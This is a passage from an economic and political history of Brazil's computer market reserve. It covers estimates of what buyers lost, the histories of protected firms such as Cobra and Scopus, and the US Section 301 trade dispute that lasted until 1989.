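The lag estimate for the early years relies on weak American data, because mid-1981 falls before the period that Berndt and Griliches analysed. They left out earlier years because the market had been very small, with only 156 models introduced before 1982. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) also questions whether the 8-bit machines sold before the IBM PC belong in one series with later microcomputers. The estimate for 1990 is more reliable because it compares Brazil with American prices from about 1985, well inside the period analysed.

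### What buyers lost

Luzio and Greenstein also estimated how much buyers would have gained if Brazil had let them import at American prices. Their formula is

Loss = k · S · (1 + k · ε / 2)

Here k is the share of the Brazilian price that a buyer would have saved, S is total spending on legally sold microcomputers, and ε measures how strongly purchases respond to price. They set ε at 1.5, an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm for all computing equipment in the United States. In 1984 the American price was 53.4% of the Brazilian one, so k was 0.466, and Brazilians spent $126.5 million:

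0.466 × $126.5m × (1 + 0.466 × 1.5 / 2) ≈ $79.6m

About $59 million of this is what buyers overpaid for the machines they bought. The other $21 million is the value they lost by not buying machines they would have bought at the lower price. The formula is an approximation that gives too low a figure when the price gap is large. An exact calculation with the same demand curve gives about $93 million.

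The losses in the working paper total $716.4 million for 1984 to 1988, or 33% of spending, whereas the abstract of the 1995 article gives a loss "approaching 20 percent". The difference is probably the gain to Brazilian manufacturers, who received part of the money that buyers overpaid. Feenstra and Taylor, working from the article, report that manufacturers gained $29 million in 1984 and that the net loss in 1986 was $164 million. Both figures are consistent with manufacturers keeping half of the overpayment (k · S). If they kept half in all five years, the net loss was about $424 million, or 19.4% of spending.

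| Year | Legal sales ($m) | Brazilian price above American price | Loss to buyers ($m) | Loss after manufacturers' gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 127 | 87% | 80 | 50 |
| 1985 | 384 | 58% | 179 | 109 |
| 1986 | 746 | 43% | 277 | 164 |
| 1987 | 644 | 18% | 112 | 62 |
| 1988 | 279 | 27% | 68 | 39 |

If this explanation is right, the 20% is the cost to Brazil as a whole and the 33% is the cost to buyers, although the abstract calls the 20% a loss to buyers. The article kept both figures, since a later page quoted by USAID still gives the loss as $716.4 million, "roughly a third" of spending.

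The lower figure is the right one for Bastable's test of national costs and gains, because money transferred from Brazilian buyers to Brazilian manufacturers stays in Brazil. But the 50% share is an assumption. Luzio and Greenstein say in the working paper that they could not estimate the manufacturers' gain without knowing the manufacturers' costs. If inefficient production used up most of the extra revenue and left little profit, the national loss was closer to 33%.

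### Why the price gap and the lag disagree

Luzio and Greenstein write that a similar computer cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil, but their price ratios support this only for 1984. The price gap had fallen to 18% by 1987, yet they also report that Brazil's lag was growing for most of this period.

The lag and the price gap normally move together. If American prices fall at a steady yearly rate g, and a Brazilian machine costs R times the American price, the lag in years is

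L = ln R / −ln(1 − g)

With American prices falling 28% a year, the 87% price gap in 1984 equals a lag of 1.9 years, and the 27% gap in 1988 equals 0.7 years. A three-year lag means Brazilians paid about 2.7 times the American price, and a five-year lag means they paid about 5.2 times.

The price gap can narrow while the lag grows, but only if foreign prices start falling more slowly. If foreign prices have been falling 40% a year and the Brazilian machine costs twice as much as the foreign one, the lag is 1.4 years. If foreign prices later fall only 10% a year for several years and the Brazilian machine costs 1.4 times as much, Brazilian buyers overpay by less, but they have to look back 3.2 years to find a foreign price as high as theirs.

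The decline in American prices did not slow in this way. According to the coefficients in Berndt and Griliches, prices fell between 29% and 36% in every year from 1984 to 1988. They had barely changed between 1983 and 1984, and that pause could add about a year to a lag measured across that period, but not three or four years.

The growing lag is therefore inconsistent with the shrinking price gap, and the regressions support the lag. Applying each country's estimated price changes after inflation to the 1984 gap gives a Brazilian price in 1988 between four and nearly five times the American one. Macmillan's article *Computer Prices in the United States and Brazil, 1982–1992* also states, in the caption to its price chart, that the American price fell by more than the Brazilian one. The working paper has at least one clear error in its index numbers. Its dollar index more than quadruples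 in the last quarter of 1988, although the coefficient behind it implies a rise of about 9%.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Correcting fully for clock speed could lower the 1988 multiple to about three. The published losses after 1984 would still be too low, because they use the shrinking price gap. With a gap of four to five times, the same formula gives a 1988 loss to buyers of more than $300 million instead of $68 million, although it is a poor approximation for a price difference that large. This problem also affects the 20% and 33% figures.

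### Tigre's comparison with Europe

By contrast, Tigre found in results published in 1992 that price differences between Brazil and the United States shrank for all information technology products from 1985 to 1989, as Tigre and Botelho (1999) report in *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge*. By 1989 a microcomputer cost only 15% more in Brazil than in England and France. Tigre and Botelho attribute the fall in prices before the reserve ended to competition and lower taxes.

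Part of the disagreement may come from comparing Brazil with Europe, where computers could cost more than in the United States. If Brazilian machines cost 27% more than American ones, as the working paper's ratio for 1988 implies, European prices would need to be only about 10% above American prices to produce Tigre's result. If Brazilian machines cost four times as much as American ones, European machines would have had to cost about three and a half times the American price, which is not credible. Tigre also found that the gap with the United States was shrinking, which the choice of country cannot explain.

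Tigre and Botelho mention that taxes and dealers' margins helped keep Brazilian retail prices above American ones in the late 1990s. Waiving the federal tax on industrial goods in that decade cut the final cost of production by 15%. A tax of that size could explain very little of a fourfold price gap, but it could account for most of the gap that Tigre found in 1989, in which case Brazilian factories were nearly competitive with European prices.

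The exchange rate distorts the dollar figures more. Luzio and Greenstein converted prices at the official rate, which the government froze for parts of 1986 and 1989 while inflation continued. Between the end of 1984 and the end of 1989, the price of an unchanged machine fell about 70% in inflation-adjusted Brazilian currency but only 49% in dollars. The multiple for 1988 is still about four using the inflation-adjusted Brazilian prices. An overvalued currency would also have made Brazilian computers look expensive compared with English and French ones, so it does not explain why Tigre's gap was so small.

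The choice of machines is a more promising explanation. Berndt and Griliches found that a three-year-old model cost about 35% more than a new model with the same features, and about 70% more when they used only list prices. Manufacturers kept selling old models to customers who valued a known product. If Tigre compared Brazilian clones with the established foreign models they copied, his foreign prices included this premium. Measured against new foreign machines of equal power, his 15% gap would then be 55% to 95%, close to the range that Luzio and Greenstein give in their text. Tigre and Botelho do not specify which machines he compared, so this is a conjecture.

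The regression also gives every listed model the same weight, regardless of how many units sold. If buyers avoided the models that were the worst value, the average machine sold was better value than the average machine listed, and the gap would be smaller in a survey of popular models.

The large gap fits better with the sharp price cuts that Brazilian manufacturers made after 1990. In 1989, Brazilian computers probably cost somewhat more than well-known models in European shops and much more than the best new American machines of equal power. Neither study found that Brazil had reached parity.

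### Smuggled computers

All of these figures describe computers that Brazilians bought legally. Luzio and Greenstein cite an estimate, reported in the *Chicago Tribune* in November 1991, that smuggled machines made up as much as 65% of the PC market by then. Large companies and public agencies were easy targets for raids, so they had to buy Brazilian computers. Individuals could buy from smugglers, whose machines were often better, but had to find an illegal repair service if something broke.

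If the 65% refers to units, smugglers sold nearly two machines for every legal one. Brazilian firms made about 99,000 microcomputers in 1990, so the same share would imply roughly 184,000 smuggled ones that year. Nobody could count illegal sales accurately. By 1991 the government had also promised to end the reserve, and buyers expected weak enforcement, so the estimate is a poor guide to the years from 1984 to 1988, for which Luzio and Greenstein calculated the losses. Some people would have smuggled computers even without the reserve, because smuggled machines also avoided taxes.

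Smuggling meant that many users were less far behind than Brazilian manufacturers, though it does not change the manufacturers' measured lag. Competition from smugglers may also have pushed down legal prices, which would help to explain the narrow gap that Tigre found.

It is harder to tell whether accounting for smuggling would raise or lower the estimated loss. The estimate leaves out people who bought smuggled machines and paid extra to cover the smuggler's risk or went without a guarantee. Luzio and Greenstein argue that competition from smugglers made demand for legal machines more sensitive to price, so the true loss was larger than their estimate. But this argument overstates the loss for buyers who would have switched from a smuggled computer to a legal import, because they already had a computer and would have gained only a lower price or better service.

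### Costs and benefits beyond the purchase price

Luzio and Greenstein's estimate counts only losses up to the purchase of a computer. They report complaints that the informatics laws held back productivity in export industries such as car-making, which used computer-controlled machine tools, but their estimate excludes any such damage. It also leaves out the value of a wider choice of models.

ITIF's *Trade Liberalization Enhances Economic Growth* (2013) summarises a study by Bruno Funchal and Jadir Soares Junior, who used the end of the import controls in 1992 to test for effects on work. They compared changes in demand for routine and non-routine work with the share of workers who used computers in 2002, and found that lower trade barriers had affected the labour market. The reserve may therefore have influenced which skills employers wanted, a harm or benefit that an index of computer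 prices would not measure.

The price studies don't count the benefits of whatever Brazilians learned. At a discount rate of 10%, those benefits would have to be worth about $52 million every year from 1989 onwards to offset the table's net losses for 1984 to 1988. They would have to be larger if the price gap was widening, and larger still to offset losses from other years and other protected products.

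Tigre and Botelho argue that the reserve produced a gain of this kind in skills. They write that it involved tens of thousands of engineers in research and development, many of whom later worked in internet businesses. The number looks high beside Evans's count of 1,353 graduates doing such work for national firms in 1983, but it could include engineers who joined later or who spent only part of their time on research. Even an accurate count would not show how much their training was worth, because some of these engineers would have learned similar skills without the reserve, at IBM, at a university or abroad.

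## Histories of the protected firms

The machines Brazilian engineers built are better evidence of what they learned than the prices customers paid. Histories of the protected firms use interviews, company records and press reports to trace how designs began, who funded them and why they sold or failed. These histories cannot show what the same engineers would have done without the reserve, because every firm they describe worked under it.

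The main histories also rely on a small circle of witnesses. In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) compares the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea, and thanks Ivan da Costa Marques for years of help with the Brazilian part. Marques worked for CAPRE and its sister company Digibrás from 1977, ran a private computer maker from 1980 to 1986 and then headed Cobra until 1990. In *Reserva de mercado*, Marques (2000) defends the policy he had helped to run. When Evans and Marques agree, they may be repeating the same recollections, so their disagreements are often more informative.

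### The size of the industry

Brazilian-owned informatics firms increased their revenue by about 37% a year between 1979 and 1987, compared with about 12% for foreign firms in Brazil. The table uses figures that Evans took mainly from government statistics.

| Year | Revenue of Brazilian-owned firms ($m) | Revenue of foreign firms ($m) | Brazilian share | Graduates in Brazilian-owned firms | Graduates in foreign firms |
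|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 190 | 640 | 23% | 1,531 | 2,521 |
| 1983 | 687 | 800 | 46% | 3,884 | 2,810 |
| 1985 | 1,400 | 1,278 | 52% | 9,064 | 3,467 |
| 1987 | 2,378 | 1,638 | 59% | 14,206 | 5,147 |
| 1989 | 4,243 | 2,920 | 59% | 17,591 | 6,522 |

The last row is less reliable than the others. Marques prints two official series that overlap in 1988. Foreign firms' revenue that year is $1.5 billion in one and $2.4 billion in the other, and the table appears to switch from one to the other after 1987. Brazil's overvalued currency also inflated dollar revenues in 1989, and the Brazilian-owned firms' total fell to $3.8 billion in 1990. Computers brought in only about half of the 1989 figure.

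A closed market would have produced fast growth in any case. The employment figures are more relevant to the engineers' goals. In 1987 Brazilian-owned firms employed about six graduates for every $1 million of revenue and foreign firms about three. This fits the theory that Brazilian owners would hire Brazilian designers, but an inefficient firm would also have many graduates for its revenue. Foreign firms more than doubled their graduate staff during the decade even though they could not sell the reserved products, so an open market would have created some of these jobs too.

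The ten largest computer firms of 1986 show how much of the market the multinationals kept.

| Firm | Sales in 1986 ($m) |
|---|---|
| IBM (foreign-owned) | 731.4 |
| Unisys, formerly Burroughs (foreign-owned) | 211.4 |
| Itautec | 111.7 |
| Cobra | 98.8 |
| Elebra | 88.1 |
| SID | 87.0 |
| Scopus | 58.0 |
| Labo | 48.6 |
| Microtec | 38.3 |
| Racimec | 37.8 |

The eight Brazilian firms had combined sales of $568 million, less than IBM's alone, but none had been a substantial computer maker ten years earlier. Rich owners had joined an industry Brazilian business had at first avoided. Itautec belonged to the group that owned Itaú, Brazil's second-largest private bank. SID belonged to Mathias Machline, who sold consumer electronics under the Sharp name, and Elebra belonged to the family that had made its fortune from the docks at Santos.

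Research spending grew far less in the country as a whole. Evans reports that Brazil spent 0.6% of its national income on research and development in 1987, a slightly smaller share than ten years earlier, and that the state paid for at least 70% of it. Almost the same number of firms of all kinds declared research spending on their tax returns in 1985 as in 1976. Computer makers were therefore exceptional in having a third of their graduates working in research in 1983.

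### Cobra and SOX

Cobra was the most direct test of technological autonomy, because the government founded it to make computers that Brazilians controlled. It began with the Argus 700, under licence from Ferranti. This machine was designed to control industrial processes, but most Brazilian customers wanted a computer for office work. The large banks kept the company going. In 1976, eleven of them took almost 40% of Cobra's shares because they wanted a better way to enter their data. Cobra licensed Sycor's data-entry machine and had committed customers before it sold the first one.

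Meanwhile, Cobra's engineers turned the universities' G-10 prototype into a minicomputer, the Cobra 500, designing both its processor architecture and its operating system. According to Evans, the 500 series outsold the foreign designs that Brazilian firms had licensed in 1977. This is good evidence of learning, since many customers chose the Brazilian design over the other machines sold inside the reserve. But those customers could not buy other foreign machines, so the sales don't show whether the 500 was as good as those.

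By 1982 the 500 was losing ground to larger minicomputers known as superminis. Cobra licensed one from Data General but had sold only about fifty by 1988. Many of its engineers thought the licence distracted them from the workstation, a powerful desktop computer, that they had begun to design in 1983.

They wanted the workstation to run Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T and used on many manufacturers' computers. AT&T refused to negotiate a general licence for Brazil. Evans writes that the US government's campaign against the reserve reinforced this refusal and may have prompted it. Cobra therefore wrote its own version, SOX, without using AT&T's code. SOX had to run programs written for Unix, so the engineers had to reproduce what Unix did. About 50 of Cobra's 200 software engineers spent six years on the project. It cost $20 million, or about 3% of the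 company's 1986 sales per year of work.

In April 1989 Cobra's SOX passed tests run by Unisoft, a Californian company that checked Unix systems for X/Open, a consortium of American and European computer makers. X/Open confirmed that Cobra was the first company to pass with a system developed independently of AT&T. This is the strongest evidence of Brazilian design skill in any of these histories, because the examiners were foreign and had no stake in the reserve.

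SOX still failed commercially. Cobra held back its workstation until the software was ready, so it missed the fastest-growing part of the market. As losses mounted in 1987, it began selling a clone of the IBM PC. The clone soon accounted for more sales than any of Cobra's large machines but earned very little, and private manufacturers complained that a state company was using public money to take their customers. Cobra also urged the government to keep licensed Unix out of Brazil, which angered other Brazilian firms that saw Unix as a way to escape dependence on IBM. AT&T later licensed Unix to SID, which removed one of the reasons to buy SOX.

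The national development bank, by then called BNDES, wanted to sell Cobra. Cukierman's *Em defesa da Cobra* describes the employees' campaign to stop the sale. Cukierman worked at the company from 1980 to 1985, and a former colleague gave him a manuscript that the employees' association drafted in 1988. In it, the association complained that BNDES would handle the sale the same way whether Cobra made computers or macaroni. It also listed the bank's informatics investments for 1987, of which Cobra received 3.3%, Sharp and SID 26% and Elebra 26%. In August, 35 people went to Brasília to lobby ministers and members of Congress, and the government postponed the sale for 60 days. The investment figures support the employees' claim that the bank was giving Cobra too little money. But they cover a single year and come from one side of the dispute, and a bank might reasonably have preferred firms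 that were not losing money.

Evans concludes that nobody could have run Cobra successfully as both a research laboratory and a seller of ordinary computers. He also doubts that rewriting Unix was the best use of Cobra's engineers, since writing programs for Brazilian users on an existing operating system might have benefited the country more. That criticism is fair for the later years, but the engineers had no easy alternative when they began, because they lacked a licence from AT&T.

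### Scopus and Unitron

Scopus, a private company, also believed that it could build competitive microcomputers without foreign licences, and it improved on standard designs instead of merely copying them. It then developed SISNE, an operating system equivalent to Microsoft's MS-DOS, which ran on the IBM PC. Scopus obtained certification that the program was its own work, but never earned a commercial return on it.

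Customers who could easily copy MS-DOS had little use for a second version of it. Evans argues that Scopus and Cobra would have earned more if SEI had refused all licences for the foreign systems, but that illegal copying, user complaints and American pressure made such a ban unsustainable. SISNE became an issue in the US trade dispute. By SEI's estimate, IBM and Unisys still held more than two-thirds of Brazil's software market in 1990, and Brazilian software exports over the previous four years had totalled about $100,000.

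In the mid-1980s Unitron, a maker of Apple II clones, reverse-engineered Apple's Macintosh, testing how far the government would support copying. Much of what made the Macintosh distinctive was software stored in its chips, so a compatible machine needed either Apple's software or an independent rewrite of it. The government refused to approve Unitron's machine.

Brazil had treated an earlier copy differently. According to Marques, Sisco, which had not taken part in the 1977 minicomputer competition, won permission to sell copies of a Data General machine. Sisco argued that it had gone further towards technological autonomy than the competition's winners, who had bought licences, because it had worked out the design itself without infringing Data General's rights. By the time Unitron applied, American companies and officials were pressing Brazil hard over software copying, and a firm could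 do the engineering that the policy was supposed to encourage and still end up with no product to sell.

### Computers for the banks

Brazil's best results came in bank automation, which the engineers who designed the reserve had not made a priority. High inflation gave banks a strong reason to automate, because money lost value every day that a cheque or payment waited for processing. Itautec, SID and Procomp built systems that linked branch terminals to a bank's central computers.

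The economist Claudio Frischtak, whose work Evans cites, found that in mid-1988 Brazilian systems cost 30% less than foreign ones of similar quality. Individual hardware components cost substantially more in Brazil, so the saving must have come from design and engineering, where Brazilian firms benefited from low salaries and knowledge of local banking. Frischtak also linked automation to higher productivity in tasks such as processing cheques.

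The price comparison may be misleading because foreign and Brazilian banks bought systems for different purposes, and because Itaú's group owned its main supplier and may have set prices to suit itself. The productivity gains are harder to dismiss. Evans attributes the success to close ties between makers and users, since the biggest banks were also among the biggest computer makers.

Under that explanation, the market reserve deserves only part of the credit. Itaú, a large IBM customer, was already designing its own networks. Evans thinks it would have invested in information technology under any policy, but that the reserve led it to manufacture as well. Without the reserve, Brazilian engineers might have written much the same banking software for imported machines.

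Itautec's attempt to build a general-purpose supermini went less well. When SEI invited firms to license superminis, it said it would prefer machines made from standard parts whose foreign designers would share everything they knew. Itautec found such a partner in Formation, a tiny company in New Jersey. Itautec's engineer Simón Schvartzman spent a winter there learning the design, and Itautec later built a much faster version. But SEI also approved Elebra's licence for the VAX, a popular machine from Digital Equipment Corporation. The VAX used Digital's own parts and came with a vast library of software. Itautec learned more than Elebra did, but customers preferred the VAX because of its software. By 1988 Itautec had sold thirty of its superminis and Elebra nearly three times as many.

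### What held the firms back

Even a skilled design team could not make a cheap computer in Brazil, because the country also protected its component makers, which charged two to five times world prices. If parts make up half the cost of a foreign computer, a Brazilian firm that paid three times as much for them would have costs twice as high, even if it was just as efficient at everything else. Evans writes that manufacturers elsewhere searched the world for the best parts, while Brazilian firms struggled to find reliable local suppliers of even simple parts such as fans and power supplies.

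Production runs were also short. Brazil's market was about 1% the size of the American one, and dozens of microcomputer makers shared it. Competition among so many firms pushed prices down but left no firm with enough sales for efficient production. SEI could have lengthened the runs by licensing only two or three firms, but that would have weakened the competition.

High prices had other causes besides the reserve. Evans cites Schmitz and Hewitt, who found that foreign subsidiaries in Brazil charged at least as much above American prices as local manufacturers did. Taxes on parts and sales affected both groups. This evidence weakens the claim that small computers would have been cheap if IBM had been allowed to build them in Brazil. Evans concedes, however, that the subsidiaries may have been charging what customers would pay.

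Firms that did research also had to compete with clone makers. The closed market benefited every Brazilian firm, whether or not it designed anything. A firm that copied a foreign machine, or secretly bought the design, avoided the cost of research and could charge less. Evans reports allegations that some of the largest microcomputer makers, including Prológica, grew this way. Honest firms became what he calls "suckers", because their research mainly reduced their own profits.

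SEI was supposed to prevent this by checking that each new product was original. It never had more than a few dozen professionals, while the hardware market alone had well over a hundred firms. The same staff had to keep multinationals out of the reserve, approve imports that had no Brazilian substitute, and plan the industry's future. As electronics spread, they also became responsible for machine tools, instruments and industrial robots. Approvals were slow and sometimes arbitrary, which was harmful in an industry where a new model could be out of date within a few years.

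Evans describes this as a conflict between policing an industry and promoting it. The firms that broke the rules belonged to the industry whose political support SEI needed to survive, so exposing them would have damaged the policy's reputation and angered its defenders. The conflict grew with the industry, because each new firm added to the lobby and to the number of products SEI had to inspect. Evans and the businesspeople he interviewed regarded SEI as unusually honest, so corruption does not explain the failure.

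Promotion would have required money for research. The 1984 law had promised it, but little arrived apart from subsidies for chip-making. Other projects received only $3 million in total in the law's first three years. By contrast, Brazil's state telephone company, Telebrás, put 2.5% of its revenue into a research centre, which designed products and handed the designs to Brazilian manufacturers. By 1987, 25 firms were making 75 of these products, including a small digital telephone exchange. Telebrás could also buy much of what its centre designed, an advantage that SEI lacked. The example suggests that Brazil had the engineers and institutions for a policy based on research and public orders, at least where one large customer dominated the market.

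### Marques's defence

Marques argues that Brazilians remember the reserve as a failure because they treat two different policies as one. The policy of the 1970s grew out of open discussion and produced good minicomputers. The security services then silenced that discussion just before the microcomputer made it most necessary.

In his account, the first policy came from a community of university teachers, military engineers and managers of state data-processing companies. They met at regular conferences and argued in two specialist publications, *Datanews* and *Dados & Idéias*. The military government was then allowing limited public debate, and the technical subject gave them some protection. The teachers wanted skilled jobs for their students, the officers wanted to understand the electronics in their weapons, and the managers wanted more choice than foreign suppliers offered.

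For Brazil's computer engineers, research meant finding out how imported machines worked until Brazilians could design equivalents. Some of the results were useful at once. Engineers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro built an add-on processor that sped up arithmetic on an ageing IBM model, so its owners could put off importing a replacement. Serpro, the finance ministry's computing company, designed a simple system for typing in tax returns. It had no video screens and used one shared disk, and it did the job more cheaply than the multinationals' equipment.

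The case for closing the market followed from this work. The engineers believed they would master a technology only when somebody manufactured, sold and repaired the product, which universities could not do. The state could not keep paying for research that brought in no revenue. Foreign companies already had laboratories at home and saw no reason to design minicomputers in Brazil, and Brazilian investors expected to lose to them in open competition. A market reserve would give Brazilian firms a reason to invest, and in return they would have to employ designers.

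Marques emphasises how modest this reserve was, since minicomputers made up only 11% of the value of Brazil's computer market in 1976. He also says that it worked, because by the early 1980s Cobra, Edisa, Labo, SID and Sisco had improved their original models and were selling new ones that Brazilian teams had designed. Citing the economist Paulo Tigre, he adds that these machines came close to foreign ones in processing speed, memory and the number of terminals they could serve.

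In 1979, the former head of the national intelligence service, SNI, became president. The team that reviewed informatics policy that year included SNI colonels, who questioned academics and officials as political suspects and tapped their telephones. Contributors to *Dados & Idéias* and speakers at the conferences retreated to purely technical subjects. Members of the team went on to run SEI, and Marques believes they had destroyed the only group able to tell them when the policy was going wrong.

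They soon needed that advice. Specialists bought minicomputers for large organisations and negotiated the price, delivery and maintenance of each one. Millions of ordinary people wanted microcomputers, and they could compare nearly identical machines by price. Small differences in cost therefore mattered far more, and SEI should have reconsidered which parts Brazil ought to make and which it ought to import. Instead, Marques writes, it applied CAPRE's minicomputer manuals to microcomputers without public discussion. Cut off from critics and customers, the firms came to look privileged and seemed to give nothing back. In his view, the policy was ready to collapse by 1990 whatever the United States did.

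In *Minicomputadores brasileiros nos anos 1970*, Marques (2003) disputes the claim that a market reserve is inherently undemocratic. He uses the political theorist Yaron Ezrahi's three accounts of how free people can create order: they can pursue their own interests in a market, reach agreement through informed discussion, or let officials act for them and judge those officials by visible results. Marques accepts that a reserve conflicts with the market account but argues that it is compatible with the other two. On this reasoning, the early policy was more democratic than the dictatorship around it.

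### The critics' answer

Critics reply that the reserve's main harms did not depend on who ran it. In a 1987 study that IBM paid for, the economist William Cline argued that the policy made consumers pay too much, delayed new technology and hurt other Brazilian industries in export markets. Evans thinks Cline exaggerated, but his own explanation of the policy's problems also barely involves the secret police. A more open agency would still have faced a small market, expensive components and firms that profited by copying.

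The group that Marques describes was open to debate but narrow. Most of its members wanted to design computers or worked for the state, and the small businesses that would pay the higher prices had little say in it. The 1984 debate in Congress supports Marques in one respect, because legislators still had minicomputers in mind and nobody had properly reconsidered the policy. But it also shows that open discussion did not necessarily correct the policy.

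His division into two periods doesn't fit the dates well. In 1979, the last year of CAPRE, Brazilian-owned firms had only 23% of the industry's revenue, and the minicomputers he counts as a success mostly came out under SEI. The engineers and the commitments to hire them did date from the 1970s. But if the benefits of those decisions took several years to appear, the harms probably did too, and some of the failures he blames on SEI may have begun under CAPRE. He also writes that microcomputers did not exist when CAPRE designed its procedures, but the July 1976 resolution had already named them.

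Marques and Evans disagree most sharply about the minicomputers. Marques says that within five years the Brazilian manufacturers no longer needed the foreign firms that had licensed the original designs to them. Evans says that those designs were already antiquated in 1977 and were an inadequate base for the next generation, which is why SEI allowed new licences in 1984. Both can be right, because Brazilian teams mastered the machines they had licensed and designed good successors, but by then foreign manufacturers had moved on to superminis.

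## How the reserve ended

Ivan da Costa Marques thought that by 1990 the market reserve was ready to collapse whatever the United States did. Trade documents from the time partly support this view. The US government threatened sanctions over Brazil's computer policy, never imposed them, and closed its case in October 1989 with the reserve still in force. Brazil dismantled the policy over the next three years under a new president, Fernando Collor, who was opening the whole economy to imports. By then many of the people who had built or profited from the reserve had stopped defending it.

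### The American complaint

On 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day, President Ronald Reagan announced an investigation of the informatics policy under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 let him restrict a country's exports to the United States if he judged its practices unreasonable and a burden on American commerce, even when they broke no trade agreement. The United States still uses Section 301, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices* (2025) describes a new case against Brazil.

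Section 301 cases usually begin with a petition from an industry, but the US government opened this one itself. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) ran the case. According to its confidential memorandum *Brazilian Informatics Section 301* (1986), the industry had not petitioned because several computer companies had large investments in Brazil and feared retaliation there. Some companies accepted that sanctions might be necessary, while others strongly opposed them. The government worried that Brazil would extend the market reserve to other industries and that other developing countries would copy it.

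The memorandum put American companies' lost sales of hardware and software at $337 million to $452 million a year. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the $1.4 billion in revenue that Brazilian-owned informatics firms had in 1985. The estimate came from the US Department of Commerce, which had an interest in a high number. It also counted sales rather than profits, and American companies might have made many of those machines in Brazil.

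In June 1988 Commerce officials put the loss at about $400 million a year, probably the middle of the same range. But when Reagan announced sanctions in November 1987, he put lost sales at only $105 million. He did not explain the difference in his statement. By then he had suspended the complaint about the market reserve itself and was responding to a dispute over software, so the lower figure may cover only that dispute.

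### Brazil's reply at the GATT

Brazil answered through the GATT, the trade agreement and forum that preceded the World Trade Organization. Its communication, GATT's *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (1985), denied any unfair practice and noted that informatics imports had been rising. Brazil was willing to discuss trade in goods under GATT rules, but not investment and other domestic policy, on which it had no international obligations.

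Paulo Nogueira Batista, Brazil's ambassador to the GATT, developed the argument at a council meeting that October. He argued that the United States could not punish Brazilian goods for Brazil's rules on services and investment, because the GATT covered only goods (Raghavan, 1985, *U.S. Retaliation on Brazilian Goods Will Violate GATT*). Brazil also declined to comment on the American investigation, because doing so would have meant accepting another country's jurisdiction.

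Brazilian officials also objected that the case had begun without prior bilateral talks, according to a diplomatic cable in KEI's *U.S. Department of State cables regarding Brazil and pharmaceutical patents and prices*. This complaint was weaker, since Brazil's own communication mentions a meeting with the Americans on 13 June 1985. Brazil had come to that meeting prepared to discuss only specific problems with goods.

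In private, American officials accepted part of Batista's argument. USTR advised against taking the case to the GATT because GATT rules did not cover investment or intellectual property and Brazil would probably reject an unfavourable ruling. But USTR believed that the market reserve and the law of similars raised serious questions under those rules. Brazil therefore had good grounds to object to unilateral sanctions, but its defence of its import controls was less certain.

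The argument returned whenever the United States came closer to imposing sanctions. In November 1986 the United States told the GATT it intended to withdraw tariff concessions from Brazil. Raghavan (1986) notes in *Brazil Protests US Move over Informatics* that GATT members had to authorise such a step jointly, after a panel had examined the dispute. A year later Brazil requested formal consultations, the stage before a panel. The United States never carried out the threat, so no panel ruled on informatics.

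### Four years of deadlines

During 1986 the Americans asked Brazil to promise not to renew its import controls when they expired in 1992, and to lift them earlier for some products. They also wanted a clear definition of informatics, fewer limits on foreign investment, deadlines for SEI's decisions and full copyright for software. Brazil's negotiators offered nothing on investment and confirmed that their definition of informatics deliberately included toy animals with a computer chip. On the import controls, they replied that President José Sarney did not intend to renew them but could not bind his successors or Congress.

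On 6 October 1986 Reagan formally found the policy unreasonable and gave the negotiators until the end of the year. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) later reported that the United States nearly imposed sanctions several times but held off after last-minute Brazilian concessions.

| Date | What Brazil had just done | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1986 | Created a group to hear companies' complaints, promised faster licensing and appeals, narrowed its import restrictions | Suspended the complaints about procedures and the market reserve |
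| 30 June 1987 | Passed a software copyright bill in the lower house | Suspended the complaint about software and kept the one about investment |
| February 1988 | Completed the software law in December 1987 | Postponed sanctions |
| 17 June 1988 | Issued rules for applying the software law | Postponed sanctions again, with no new deadline |

The concessions left the ownership rule intact. *Memorandum on Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (Reagan, 1986) praised the administrative reforms but found too little progress on software and investment. Six months later, *Memorandum on Brazil-United States Computer-Related Trade* (Reagan, 1987) suspended the software complaint before Brazil's upper house had voted on the bill. The White House admitted in a statement the same day that Brazil had not fully met American concerns in any area (Reagan Library, 1987).

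### The MS-DOS decision

The truce lasted less than three months. In September 1987 SEI refused to let six Brazilian computer companies license Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system, on the grounds that the Brazilian firm Scopus already made a "functionally equivalent" program, SISNE.

SISNE resembled MS-DOS 3.0, but Microsoft had since released versions 3.2 and 3.3, which had no Brazilian equivalent. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* inferred that SEI meant to protect future versions of SISNE as well. SEI had a reasonable motive, since Scopus could hardly recover its costs if every other firm bought from Microsoft. But the decision forced computer makers, and eventually their customers, to wait for Scopus to catch up with MS-DOS, which kept improving.

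Microsoft complained, and on 13 November Reagan announced that he would raise tariffs on Brazilian exports and ban imports of the computer products covered by the reserve. He argued that SEI's precedent "effectively bans U.S. companies from the Brazilian software market" (Reagan Library, 1987). That claim was too broad, because IBM and Unisys still dominated the market. But the danger was real for microcomputer software, because under SEI's reasoning a Brazilian firm that reproduced a foreign program could have the original shut out.

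Brazil's Congress completed the software law in December, shortly before American hearings on the sanctions. The law strengthened copyright and eased imports, and the finance minister, Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, predicted that it would let in the newer versions of MS-DOS. He also insisted that the 1984 informatics law was untouchable.

The rules issued in 1988 still let officials exclude a foreign program if they judged a Brazilian one equivalent. Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, complained that officials could use this power arbitrarily. But because retaliation would have had serious consequences, he gave Brazil "the benefit of the doubt" and postponed the sanctions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Postpones Curbs on Trade With Brazil*. The United States ended the investigation in October 1989, according to the USITC.

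Another dispute from the same years did end in sanctions, but it was unrelated to the market reserve. American drug companies petitioned their government in 1987 because Brazil gave no patents on medicines. On 20 October 1988 Reagan imposed tariffs of 100% on certain Brazilian paper products, drugs and consumer electronics, which had earned about $39 million a year in the United States. Brazil challenged the tariffs at the GATT. *Brazil U.S. Dispute Referred to GATT Panel for Adjudication* (Raghavan, 1989) describes how Brazil obtained a panel in February 1989 after the United States had twice blocked one.

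### Exporters, users and computer makers

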